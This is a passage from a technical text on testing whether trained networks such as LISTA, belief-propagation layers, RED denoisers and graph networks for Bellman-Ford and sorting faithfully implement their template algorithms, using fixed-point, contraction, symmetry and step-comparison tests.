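The layer has stopped when $n_{\text{new}} = n_{\text{old}}$. Subtracting $\tilde n$ from both sides turns this into $H(d) = d$. Belief propagation has stopped when its next message equals its last one, which means $d = 0$. The comparison therefore depends only on which values of $d$ satisfy $H(d) = d$:

- Theorem 1: if $H(0) = 0$, every fixed point of belief propagation is a fixed point of the trained layer.
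- Theorem 2: if no nonzero $d$ satisfies $H(d) = d$, every fixed point of the trained layer is a fixed point of belief propagation.
- Corollary 2.1: if zero is the only solution of $H(d) = d$, the two sets of fixed points are identical.

A designer can guarantee the corollary's condition by setting $H(d) = d + G(d) - G(0)$, where $G$ is an invertible network. Then $H(d) = d$ requires $G(d) = G(0)$, which holds only at $d = 0$ because $G$ is invertible.

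The function $H(d) = d^2$, applied to each entry of a message, breaks the condition. It keeps belief propagation's fixed points because $H(0) = 0$, but the layer also stops at $d = 1$. In the two-variable example from the previous section, the factor $f_1$ has only one neighbour, so its belief propagation message is always (1, 2). Suppose the second entry is stuck at $d = 1$. One unit on the logarithmic scale is a factor of about 2.72, so the message becomes (1, 5.44), and the belief that $X_1 = 1$ rises from 0.667 to 0.845. The layer has stopped and the belief is normalized, but belief propagation's next update would still change the message by one unit.

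Running the layer from random starting points would probably miss this fault. Since $\tilde n$ is constant for $f_1$, each round replaces $d$ with $d^2$. Differences between −1 and 1 shrink to zero, and those outside this range grow without limit, so only a start at exactly 1 or −1 leads to the false stop. The function $H(d) = 1.5d - 0.5d^2$ also stops at 0 and 1, but every starting difference between 0 and 3 leads to 1. A test that starts exactly at the solution therefore passes, even though starting slightly above it leads the message to the wrong value. Testers should start the layer near the solution as well as at it.

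Corollary 2.1 identifies where the layer can stop, but it doesn't guarantee that the layer will get there. Choosing $G(d) = d$ gives $H(d) = 2d$, which satisfies the corollary but doubles the error in $f_1$'s message every round. The previous section's result that the layer settles within $\ell$ rounds on a tree of height $\ell$ needs a similar restriction. Kuck and colleagues' proof assumes that a message stays constant once its incoming messages do, but $H$ also depends on the previous message. Even ordinary damping with $\alpha = ½$ only halves the difference each round, so slow convergence on a tree is not evidence of a fault.

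In practice, the trained layer converged on all 50 grids from the first section, while belief propagation converged on 44. The layer's median speed-up was 1.7. The grids are 10 × 10 Ising models, with binary variables and neighbours that favour equal values. Kuck and colleagues trained the layer on 50 other grids of the same kind, varying the number of rounds between 5 and 30, and then ran it to convergence on the test grids.

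For grids of this kind, every fixed point of belief propagation gives a lower bound on $Z$, so a higher estimate is closer to the true value. On the 10 grids where the trained layer found clearly better fixed points, its estimate of $\log Z$ was 3 to 22 higher than belief propagation's. On the 44 grids where belief propagation converged, its estimate was never more than 1.7 higher than the trained layer's.

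Kuck and colleagues counted a run as converged when no factor-to-variable message changed by more than $10^{-5}$ in a round. That criterion measures how much the trained layer changes the messages, which can be much less than belief propagation's residual $d$. A layer equivalent to damping with $\alpha = 0.999$ changes them by only a thousandth of $d$, so it would meet the criterion with a residual of 0.01. Reporting $d$ as well would take almost no extra work, because the layer already computes it.

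### Contraction tests

A tester can also ask whether the layer always brings states closer together. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the smallest $\rho$ for which

$$\|T_\theta(u) - T_\theta(v)\| \le \rho\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all states } u, v$$

If $\rho < 1$, the layer is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point. After $k$ steps, the distance to that point is at most $\rho^k$ times the starting distance. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) uses this theorem as its starting point.

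If the template's step is a contraction with constant $\rho$, the residual $r$ also bounds the remaining error, since the state is at most $r/(1-\rho)$ from the template's solution. In the Lasso example, $\rho = ½$ and $r = 0.05$, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the true distance. With $\rho = 0.999$, the same residual would allow a distance of up to 50.

The tester can look for violations by sampling pairs of nearby states and comparing their distances before and after the layer. One pair that moves apart proves that the layer is not a contraction, but sampling can't prove that it is one. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each operation inside the layer can stretch distances gives a guaranteed upper bound on $\rho$, though often a very loose one.

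Many good templates would fail a contraction test themselves. ISTA is a form of proximal gradient descent, for which *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (Tan, Mukherjee and Tang, 2025) gives the rate $\rho = \max(|1 - \alpha L|,\, |1 - \alpha\mu|)$ with step size $\alpha$. For ISTA, $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. It is zero whenever the dictionary has more patterns than the signal has pixels, which makes $\rho$ at least 1. Belief propagation with several fixed points can't be a contraction either. Mehmood and colleagues point out that the heavy-ball method, a form of gradient descent with momentum, is not a contraction in general, although it can converge.

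Passing the test is little evidence that the network's answer is right. The layer that halves every state is a contraction, and it converges to zero whatever the input. *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that convergence to a fixed point doesn't show what kind of solution the network has reached. Convergence can also be too slow to be useful, a concern that Ding and colleagues raise for some medical imaging problems. At $\rho = 0.999$, it takes about 6,900 steps to guarantee that the error falls by a factor of 1,000.

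Even when the states converge quickly, their derivatives may not. A tester might want these derivatives to see how the output responds to a small change in a parameter, and training needs them too. Mehmood and colleagues study the "curse of unrolling", in which the error in the derivative grows during the early steps while the state approaches the solution. For example, gradient descent on $\tfrac{1}{2}ux^2 - x$ at $u = 1$ converges to $x = 1/u$, whose derivative with respect to $u$ is −1. With step size 0.1 and a starting point of $x = 11$, ten steps reduce the distance to the solution from 10 to about 3.5, while the error in the derivative rises from 1 to about 3.5.

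The derivative error can grow over the first few steps because each derivative step uses the current state, which is still wrong, and these errors accumulate before they fade. Mehmood and colleagues' bound on the derivative error contains the term $k\rho^{k-1}$, which at $\rho = 0.9$ grows until about the tenth step. They reduce the problem by leaving the early steps out of the derivative calculation. Because the untrained algorithm can behave the same way, a derivative that worsens over the first few layers is not evidence that the network no longer implements its template.

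### When no single layer repeats

Both directions of the fixed-point test require applying one layer repeatedly, but a LISTA network with separate parameters in each layer has no single layer to repeat. Repeating its last layer would test a computation that the network never performs. Mukherjee and colleagues report that unrolled reconstruction networks typically have at most 20 layers and give worse images when run for longer than in training. Without further assumptions, the output of such networks is generally not a fixed point of any known map. Ablin and colleagues' theorem about the weights of convergent LISTA networks doesn't help, because it concerns the limit of infinitely many layers.

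A network without a fixed point can still give good answers. A network trained to minimize squared error against true images approximates the average of the images that could have produced the measurements, weighted by their probability. That average may be an excellent reconstruction even if it doesn't minimize the template's objective. Kuck and colleagues similarly gave up convergence guarantees on graphs used to study community detection, where they used 30 layers of a more flexible kind and a trained final stage. The validation error in $\log Z$ was 4.15, compared with 11.14 for belief propagation.

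Deep equilibrium models restore a fixed point by using the same parameters at every step and defining the output as the state that the layer leaves unchanged. In the imaging versions that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, the layer is also a contraction, and running it for more steps than in training doesn't degrade the image. However, sharing parameters makes the network less flexible, which can reduce image quality.

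Sharing parameters doesn't ensure that the layer stops at correct answers. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network that solves Sudoku puzzles by applying one module repeatedly. The network has no template algorithm, but the justification for its training method assumes that its internal state stops changing once the answer is correct. On hard puzzles like those in its training data, it kept every correct answer it reached. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed to fill in the one missing cell.

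The network also failed in the opposite way on some hard puzzles, where its state converged to a wrong answer and stayed there. Ren and Liu repaired the instability on easy puzzles by adding a partly solved copy of each training puzzle, which also raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) instead adds loss terms that push the state towards a stable equilibrium. The easy puzzles matter most for testing because a fixed-point test restricted to the difficulty seen in training would have missed the instability.

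### Denoisers that leave nothing to minimize

A network can stop exactly where its update equation says it should and still lose the meaning of the template's solution. Many image reconstruction methods minimize

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|Ax - y\|^2 + \lambda\,\rho(x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the measurements, $A$ a model of the camera or scanner, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. From here on, $\rho$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Regularization by denoising, or RED, builds the penalty from an existing denoiser $f$, which can be a trained network. Its algorithms look for an image that satisfies

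$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}A^\top(Ax - y) + \lambda\,(x - f(x)) = 0$$

The first term is the gradient of the measurement error. The whole expression is the gradient of an objective only if $x - f(x)$ is the gradient of some penalty.

Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, proved that no penalty has $x - f(x)$ as its gradient if the Jacobian of the denoiser $f$ is not symmetric. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$, which measure how output pixel $i$ responds to input pixel $j$. If $x - f(x)$ were the gradient of a penalty, the Jacobian of $x - f(x)$ would consist of the penalty's second derivatives. These don't depend on the order of differentiation, so entries $(i, j)$ and $(j, i)$ would be equal.

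Suppose a denoiser for two pixels is $f(x_1, x_2) = (\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_2,\ \tfrac{1}{2}x_2)$. The first output depends on both inputs but the second depends only on $x_2$, so no penalty has $x - f(x)$ as its gradient. If $A$ is the identity, RED with a small step size still converges to a single point where its residual is zero, even though its updates do not follow the gradient of any objective.

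To test real denoisers, Reehorst and Schniter moved each input pixel up and down by 0.001 and recorded the change in every output pixel. From the estimated Jacobian $J$ they computed

$$e = \frac{\|J - J^\top\|_F^2}{\|J\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A symmetric Jacobian gives zero, and the two-pixel denoiser gives 0.22. The table lists their averages over 17 image patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

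| Denoiser | Symmetry error |
|---|---|
| Wavelet soft-thresholding | $5 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| DnCNN, a neural network | 0.0172 |
| TNRD, a neural network | 0.0378 |
| Non-local means, which averages similar patches | 0.250 |
| BM3D, which filters groups of similar patches | 1.22 |
| Median filter | 1.50 |

The two neural networks were much closer to symmetric than the other failing denoisers. But $e$ is a ratio of squares, so DnCNN's 0.0172 means $J - J^\top$ was still about 13% of the size of $J$. Any real asymmetry rules out an exact penalty, though the test doesn't measure how much the asymmetry harms the images.

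RED's penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top(x - f(x))$, requires the denoiser $f$ to pass the symmetry test and to be locally homogeneous, meaning that scaling the input by a factor close to 1 scales the output by the same factor. Wavelet thresholding has a symmetric Jacobian but isn't homogeneous enough, so RED's gradient formula had a relative squared error of 0.381 for this denoiser.

Reehorst and Schniter also ran RED with the median filter on a noisy picture of a starfish. The residual of RED's equation approached zero, but the objective that RED was supposed to minimize didn't decrease. A tester who measured only the residual would have missed this. RED can still produce very good images. Reehorst and Schniter's alternative explanation for this is that $f(x) - x$ approximates the direction in which images become more probable, which doesn't require a symmetric Jacobian.

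### Building the objective into the denoiser

Later designs make the Jacobian symmetric by construction. *Gradient Step Denoiser for convergent Plug-and-Play* (2021) uses a denoiser of the form $D(x) = x - \nabla g(x)$, where a neural network computes the single number $g(x)$. The Jacobian of $D$ is the identity minus the matrix of second derivatives of $g$, so it is symmetric for any parameters, and a symmetry test mostly checks that the code is correct. Using a standard network for $g$ gave poor results, but the denoiser matched the best of the time with $g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - N(x)\|^2$, where $N$ can be an ordinary denoising network.

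Plug-and-play methods need a stronger property. They replace the template's proximal operator with a denoiser. A proximal operator is a function that returns the best compromise between staying close to its input and reducing a penalty, and ISTA's soft-threshold function is one example. *Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization* (2022) shows that the denoiser $D$ is a proximal operator if $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 - g(x)$ is convex. This holds if $\nabla g$ is a contraction, which the designers encouraged by adding a term to the training loss. A loss term can't guarantee a contraction on every image, so a contraction test is useful here.

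Ding and colleagues instead learn the penalty itself. If a learned step fails their descent conditions, the network replaces it with an ordinary descent step. They prove that the limit points of a specified subsequence of states are stationary points of the learned objective, meaning points where its generalized gradient includes zero.

Ordinary denoisers still need the symmetry test. Hurault (2026), in *Convergent Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Annealed Noise Levels*, notes that deep denoisers do not in practice have the form $x - \nabla g(x)$ unless they are designed to. *On the convergence of an adaptive denoiser driven iterative regularization* (2026) assumes a symmetric Jacobian throughout, so its results don't cover a denoiser that fails the test.

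Even with a repaired denoiser, the fixed points depend on settings such as the noise level and step size. Practitioners often start with a high noise level, which recovers coarse structure, and lower it to bring out detail. Hurault proves that such runs approach stationary points of the objective for the final noise level, so a tester has to compute the residual at that level. Plug-and-play proximal gradient descent with step size $\gamma$ minimizes $f + \phi/\gamma$, where $f$ now measures the mismatch with the measurements and $\phi$ is the denoiser's penalty. ISTA avoids this dependence on $\gamma$ by scaling its threshold with the step size, but a plug-and-play method uses the same denoiser at every step size. Two runs with different step sizes can therefore stop at different images even when the denoiser is an exact proximal operator.

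## Comparing outputs and intermediate steps with the untrained algorithm

The tester runs the reference algorithm and the trained network on the same inputs, compares their final answers, and then compares their states one step at a time. Unlike a fixed-point test, this method does not need a layer that repeats, and it checks how the network reaches its answer.

The network can differ from the algorithm without being wrong. If a graph has two shortest routes of equal length, the network and Bellman-Ford can return different ones and both be correct. The tester therefore has to define in advance what counts as a disagreement, with a tolerance for numerical differences and a rule for ties.

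### What a run of agreements proves

Suppose the network agrees with the algorithm on all of $n$ random inputs. If it disagrees on a fraction $p$ of all such inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. A tester can reject any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves, with 95% confidence,

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand agreements therefore put the disagreement rate below about 0.3%. Getting below 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases without an error, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates for software that reads financial documents.

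The bound on the error rate holds only if the test cases are independent. A graph with 16 nodes yields 16 answers, but one faulty comparison inside the network can make several of them wrong, so a thousand graphs count as a thousand cases, not 16,000. The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so a thousand agreements on graphs with 16 nodes do not bound the error rate on graphs with 64.

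### Matching internal vectors to the algorithm's variables

Comparing intermediate states is easy in a LISTA network, because each layer outputs a vector of pattern weights and the tester can subtract ISTA's vector from it. A graph network for shortest paths may hold 128 numbers at each node, none of them labelled as the distance. The tester then needs a map from these numbers to the algorithm's variables, and usually trains one.

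A powerful map can create the agreement it is supposed to measure. For example, if the vectors still contain the original edge lengths, the map could compute the distances itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for a demanding comparison that replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another input, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also found maps that gave 100% agreement on a sentence-completion task for language models with random, untrained parameters.

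A tester should therefore choose a simple family of maps beforehand, such as linear functions, then fit the map on one set of inputs and score it on another. Repeating the procedure on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the agreement comes from the map. However, a faithful network would fail the test if it stored a distance in a form that no linear map could recover.

### Comparison with faulty versions of Bellman-Ford

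An agreement rate of, say, 93% is hard to interpret on its own, because a different algorithm might agree with the reference just as often. Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, therefore compared a trained graph network with Bellman-Ford and with three deliberately faulty versions of it:

- Greedy-Ford compares only the lengths of single edges, not total distances.
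- Decay-Ford multiplies the distances by a constant.
- Noisy-Ford adds small random errors to the distances.

Each version represents a simpler or slightly wrong method that the network might have learned, though some setting of the network's parameters runs Bellman-Ford exactly. The network's only nonlinear operation was a maximum, but it could compute a minimum by negating the numbers, taking their maximum, and negating the result. At every round, training supervised each node's distance and its pointer to the previous node on the best route found so far.

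The network's final answers were closer to those of true Bellman-Ford than to those of any faulty version. They were far from Greedy-Ford's, which is good evidence that the network hadn't learned to compare single edges. The evidence against the other two faults is weaker, because the network's answers were also close to the answers those faulty versions gave.

Small faults like these change an answer only when two routes have nearly equal lengths. Suppose one route to a node is a single edge of length 0.78, and another has two edges of length 0.4 each. Bellman-Ford takes the single edge, since 0.78 is less than 0.80. A faulty version that multiplies the stored distance by 0.9 before adding the next edge computes 0.76 for the two-edge route and takes it instead. If the single edge had length 0.6, both versions would choose it. A tester who wants to distinguish the network from a particular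 faulty version should therefore collect inputs on which that version and Bellman-Ford disagree.

### Correct answers that the network undid

Mirjanić and colleagues found that nearly all the wrong final answers had been right at an earlier step. Only about one percent of nodes never had a correct prediction.

Once Bellman-Ford has found a node's true shortest distance, later rounds never change it, because no other route is shorter. A correct pointer can still change. A node can point to the right neighbour while that neighbour's own distance is still too large, and Bellman-Ford may then switch temporarily to another neighbour. An early correct pointer therefore doesn't prove that the network had already found the shortest route. But Bellman-Ford always finishes with a correct pointer, so a network that ends with a wrong one has not followed the algorithm.

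In one example, a more elaborate network ran on a ten-node graph. After four steps, every node it had reached had the correct pointer. The fifth step only had to add the last node, but the network also wrongly changed three other pointers. In each case, the predicted distances of the two routes were close, such as 1.41 and 1.45. The researchers saw the same pattern in all the Bellman-Ford errors they examined.

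They suspect the maximum operation is the cause. During training, it passes the correction signal only to the largest message, so if two messages are nearly equal, the network gets no signal about the other when it picks the wrong one. They replaced the maximum with a softmax-weighted average, which passes some signal to every message. With this change, accuracy on graphs with half as many edges as the training graphs rose from 87% to 96.5%.

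The repair improved the answers by moving the network away from its template. With the setting used, a softmax-weighted minimum turns 0.60 and 0.61 into about 0.603, whereas Bellman-Ford would return exactly 0.60. A tester who looked only at the answers would conclude that the repaired network was more faithful, although its layers can no longer take an exact minimum.

The network also differed from Bellman-Ford in that extra steps lowered its accuracy, while extra rounds of the algorithm change nothing. Stopping early lowered accuracy more, as one would expect if the network reaches new nodes at about the same rate as the algorithm.

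### Changing the input without changing the run

Some changes to a graph leave Bellman-Ford's decisions the same, so a tester can compare two runs of the network without running the algorithm. The simplest is to multiply every edge length by a positive number $\lambda$. This multiplies all distances by $\lambda$ and leaves every pointer the same at every round. Adding a constant to every edge can change the pointers, because it adds more to routes with more edges.

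The network failed this scaling test. When Mirjanić and colleagues halved the chance that two nodes share an edge, typical distances grew and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Scaling the edge lengths down restored the accuracy. Since scaling leaves the correct pointers unchanged, a network that ran Bellman-Ford would have scored the same before and after it. This network had apparently learned to handle only the range of distances common in training. Its pointer was wrong at every node where it predicted a distance above 1.5.

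A second symmetry changes the edges by different amounts. Give each node $u$ an arbitrary number $h(u)$, and replace the length of each edge from $u$ to $v$ with

$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

Along any route, the $h$ values of the intermediate nodes cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The length of every route from the source $s$ to a node $v$ therefore changes by the same amount, $h(s) - h(v)$. The shortest route remains the shortest, and the new distance is $\hat{d}(v) = d(v) + h(s) - h(v)$. The same argument applies to routes with a limited number of edges, so Bellman-Ford makes the same choices in every round.

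The table shows a graph with three nodes, where $S$ is the source and $h(S) = 0$, $h(A) = 0.3$ and $h(B) = 0.1$.

| | Original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from $S$ to $A$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Edge from $A$ to $B$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Edge from $S$ to $B$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shortest distance to $A$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Shortest distance to $B$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bellman-Ford's pointer for $B$ | $S$ | $S$ |
| Pointer for $B$ if only single edges count | $A$ | $S$ |

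Bellman-Ford takes the direct edge from $S$ to $B$ in both graphs. A greedy rule picks the shortest edge into $B$, so its choice of predecessor changes from $A$ to $S$. A tester can detect the fault from this change without knowing the correct answer.

Mirjanić and colleagues generated several families of graphs, with the graphs in each family related by reweighting, and plotted the network's internal vectors in a few dimensions. The families formed clearly separate clusters, which suggests that the network represents graphs with the same execution in similar ways. Counting how often reweighting changes a pointer would be a more direct test, because vectors can lie close together and still produce different answers.

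Both symmetries require care with the range of inputs. The researchers had trained the network on edge lengths between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning no edge, so they chose $h$ to keep the new lengths inside that range. Otherwise, the network might fail only because the new lengths were outside the range it was trained on.

### Why random inputs miss rare failures

Random tests can mislead badly, as the Neural GPU shows. Kaiser and Sutskever introduced this network in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). It repeats the same small set of operations for as many steps as the input has symbols. It has no template algorithm, but its outputs can be checked against ordinary arithmetic. They trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, then tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits and found no errors. Only a few of the 729 networks in a typical search generalized that far.

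A year later, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reported networks of the same kind that were right on more than 99% of long random sums. These networks typically failed when a sum required carrying a 1 through more than about 20 positions, which random sums almost never require. A carry continues past a position only if exactly one of the two bits there is 1, which happens half the time, so the chance of a carry lasting $k$ steps is about $2^{-k}$.

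Even a sum of two random 2,000-bit numbers has at most about a two-in-a-million chance of containing a 30-step carry. A thousand random sums without an error put the failure rate below 0.3%, but that bound is more than a thousand times too loose to reveal this fault.

Adding difficult examples to the training data didn't solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, which limited carries to 20 steps, and the networks usually handled 20-step carries but not 30-step ones. Luck in training mattered more. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 copies of a network for decimal addition, identical except for their random starting points. In 94% of them, the error rate passed 50% once carries reached 7 to 9 digits. Another 5.5% stayed below that rate up to at least 33 digits, and the best did so up to 112. We therefore can't learn much about one trained copy by testing another.

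Networks trained to multiply had similar faults. A network with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers failed much more often on highly symmetric numbers. It could also multiply 2 by 2 but got the answer wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Different copies failed on different padded numbers, so comparing several copies would expose this fault but not the carry fault, which all the copies shared.

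*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) later reported trained networks with less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. This was progress in training, but a network with that error rate could still fail on every long carry.

The remedy is to design test inputs that are hard for the algorithm, such as additions with long carries. Hard inputs for Bellman-Ford include graphs with near-ties, large total distances, or shortest routes with many edges, which random dense graphs rarely contain. The tester can draw a separate random sample from each group of hard inputs and apply the $3/n$ bound to each. However, the groups cover only the difficulties the tester thought of, and testing inputs up to any finite length cannot, in general, prove that the network agrees with the algorithm on all inputs.

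### What the steps add to the answers

All correct sorting methods give the same sorted list, so identifying which method a network uses requires checking its intermediate states. Insertion sort builds up a sorted section from the left, one item at a time, so a network that follows it must have the right partial order after every step. Few other computations would pass through all of these states, so matching them is much stronger evidence that the network implements insertion sort than matching the final list.

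The tester can restart the network from the algorithm's state at each step and compare only the next state, which finds errors in single steps. The tester can also let the network continue from its own states, which shows whether small errors accumulate. A network can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, examined a standard graph network trained to imitate insertion sort. Its trained readout turns the network's final vectors into a sorted list. They applied this readout after every step on 64 lists of 16 numbers. After four steps, 32 of the lists came out fully sorted, although insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The network also predicted the algorithm's intermediate states poorly throughout. The readout's early success is strong evidence that the network doesn't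 follow insertion sort, but it doesn't identify the method the network uses, since training prepared the readout only for the last step.

For a closer comparison on graph algorithms, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, calculated parameters that make a graph network run the algorithm exactly, without training, and compared this compiled network with trained ones. They compared the predicted states and the attention weights, which determine how much each node takes from each neighbour. For Bellman-Ford and for breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from the source, the trained networks resembled the algorithm only in the early steps. Accuracy was a poor guide to this resemblance. The breadth-first search networks averaged about 95% accuracy on graphs larger than those in training, but their predictions of the intermediate states soon went wrong.

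A trained network may run the same algorithm as a compiled network without matching it, because other parameter settings that run the algorithm may use attention differently. Saldyt and Kambhampati also note that the network for breadth-first search may track the right information internally but fail to turn it into correct predictions of the intermediate states.

The comparison has to be looser for optimization networks. Hadou and Ribeiro plotted their networks alongside dual ascent, a method for problems with constraints. Dual ascent assigns a penalty weight to violating each constraint, finds the best solution under those weights, and then adjusts them. As in the LISTA experiment, the networks trained with a progress constraint on each layer approached the solution steadily, though here with mild oscillations. Those trained only on final outputs made large detours and, unlike ordinary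 LISTA, did not reach the solution.

Results can also differ between training runs. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) looked for intermediate results inside language models that work through arithmetic in internal vectors instead of words. On a three-step task, the intermediate results became readable one after another in some runs, but only the last one became readable in others.

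### When training has already forced the steps to match

Loss terms for the intermediate states can help training, but they make agreement on those states less informative, because the tester then measures the same quantity that training reduced. A small difference on inputs similar to the training inputs mostly shows that training reduced those loss terms.

The network can also learn to predict the algorithm's states without using them. One part of each vector might hold the supervised distance while the network computes the final answer from another part that doesn't depend on it. The predicted steps would then match the algorithm's perfectly but wouldn't show how the network reached its answer.

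A trained network's answers can be independent of the steps it was supervised on. In the insertion-sort network, the loss on the final answer fell quickly while the loss on the steps hardly moved. When Saldyt and Kambhampati removed step supervision, average accuracy was about 99% for breadth-first search and 90% for Bellman-Ford, no worse than with it. A mismatch with the algorithm is therefore especially informative after step supervision, because the network has departed from the algorithm despite being trained directly to follow its steps.

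The tester can recover an independent test by comparing steps on inputs unlike those in training, or by leaving one of the algorithm's variables out of the supervision and checking whether the network tracks it anyway. Some shortcuts also work on new inputs, so the first test can miss them.

The designer can also make the supervised state the only information that passes from one step to the next. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did this in a second network for insertion sort. After each step, it keeps only the list of numbers and a four-bit code marking each position's role in the algorithm. They trained it on lists of 16 numbers, then ran it from its own states on lists of 64 and 128. It predicted every role correctly and sorted every list.

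That match is much better evidence than agreement on the training lengths, because the longer runs had no supervision and the network had no hidden state that could carry a different computation. But the design also supplied much of the algorithm. The network received the result of every comparison between neighbouring numbers, and it needed an extra training signal marking when each item had reached its place. Without that signal, it sorted none of the lists correctly, even at the length it was trained on.

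## Reading the learned parameters against the algorithm's own

Comparing runs of the network and the algorithm tests only the inputs tried. Some networks allow a check that covers every input, because each learned parameter is a number or a matrix with a known role in the algorithm. In LISTA, every trained value is a step size, a threshold or a matrix that replaces the dictionary, so a tester can check whether ISTA could have used the same values.

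Subtracting the textbook values from the trained ones is a poor way to compare them because rescaled weights can carry out the same computation, as in the shortest-path network. Monga and colleagues also remark that it is difficult to get a sense of what LISTA's learned parameters look like. The tester needs a combination of parameters that rescaling does not change, and a theorem about the value that combination must take.

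### When a LISTA layer is an ISTA step

Ablin and colleagues provide both for a LISTA layer with a trained matrix $W$ and two trained positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\phi(z, x) = \mathrm{ST}\big(z - \alpha W^\top (Dz - x),\; \beta\lambda\big)$$

$W$ replaces the dictionary $D$ in setting the direction of the step, $\alpha$ scales the step, and $\beta$ sets the threshold. Doubling $W$ and halving $\alpha$ leaves both the layer and the matrix $\frac{\alpha}{\beta}W$ unchanged. If that matrix equals $D$, then $\alpha W = \beta D$, and the layer is an ISTA step with step size $\beta$.

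Their lemma proves the converse. Suppose the columns of $D$ have length 1, with no duplicates, and the layer leaves every Lasso solution unchanged, for all inputs scaled so that the largest $|D_j^\top x|$ is 1. Then $\frac{\alpha}{\beta}W = D$. The proof takes three steps:

1. If a Lasso solution $z^*$ gives pattern $j$ a positive weight, then $D_j^\top(Dz^* - x) = -\lambda$. For the layer to leave that weight unchanged, $\alpha W_j^\top(Dz^* - x)$ must equal $-\beta\lambda$.
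2. Multiplying the Lasso condition by $\beta$ and subtracting it gives $(\alpha W_j - \beta D_j)^\top(Dz^* - x) = 0$.
3. Now take the input $x = D_j + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and perpendicular to $D_j$. Its solution puts weight $1-\lambda$ on pattern $j$ and none elsewhere, so $Dz^* - x = -\lambda D_j - \varepsilon$. Varying $\varepsilon$ shows that $\alpha W_j - \beta D_j$ is perpendicular to every direction, so it must be zero.

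So a layer of this form that keeps all of ISTA's fixed points can differ from ISTA only in its step size.

Their theorem extends the lemma to deep networks. It assumes that the parameters converge as the layers get deeper, and that the output converges to the Lasso solution uniformly over the same set of inputs. Then $\frac{\alpha}{\beta}W$ approaches $D$. Ablin and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on a dictionary of 20 patterns with 10 pixels each, and the distance between the two matrices fell towards zero in the deep layers, which had learned only a step size.

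The theorem describes an infinite sequence of layers, so no finite network can violate it. It also places no condition on the early layers, so their outputs can be inaccurate. In *The Geometry of LISTA*, van Gorp, Nolan and colleagues (2025) trained ten-layer networks only on the final output and found large errors in the intermediate outputs, which dropped sharply towards the last layer.

### A correct run on a different problem

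When $\frac{\alpha}{\beta}W$ differs from $D$, the way it differs can show what the layer is doing instead. Take the dictionary $D = 1$, with $x = 2$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $W = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The layer is then

$$z \;\mapsto\; \mathrm{ST}(0.5z + 1,\; 0.5\beta)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the update is an ISTA step. Starting from 0, it produces 0.75, 1.125 and 1.3125, and converges to 1.5, the Lasso solution. With $\beta = 0.4$, it produces 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, and converges to 1.6.

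A tester who saw only the final answer would record an error of 0.1. The parameters explain this error, because they show that 1.6 is the exact solution of the Lasso with $\lambda = 0.4$ and that every step is a correct ISTA step for that problem. In general, if $\frac{\alpha}{\beta}W = cD$ for some positive $c$, the layer runs ISTA with $\lambda/c$ in place of $\lambda$, and here $c = 1.25$. The network passes if the specification lets training choose $\lambda$, but not if it fixes $\lambda$ in advance.

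A matrix $W$ whose direction differs from that of $D$ may still correspond to a recognizable problem. *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses matrices of the form $W = G^\top G D$. For these, $W^\top(Dz - x)$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|G(Dz - x)\|^2$, so the layer can run ISTA on a problem that weights the measurement errors differently. The tester can look for this by checking whether $W^\top D$ is symmetric. If it isn't, $W^\top(Dz - x)$ isn't the gradient of any function, for the same reason that an asymmetric denoiser has no penalty.

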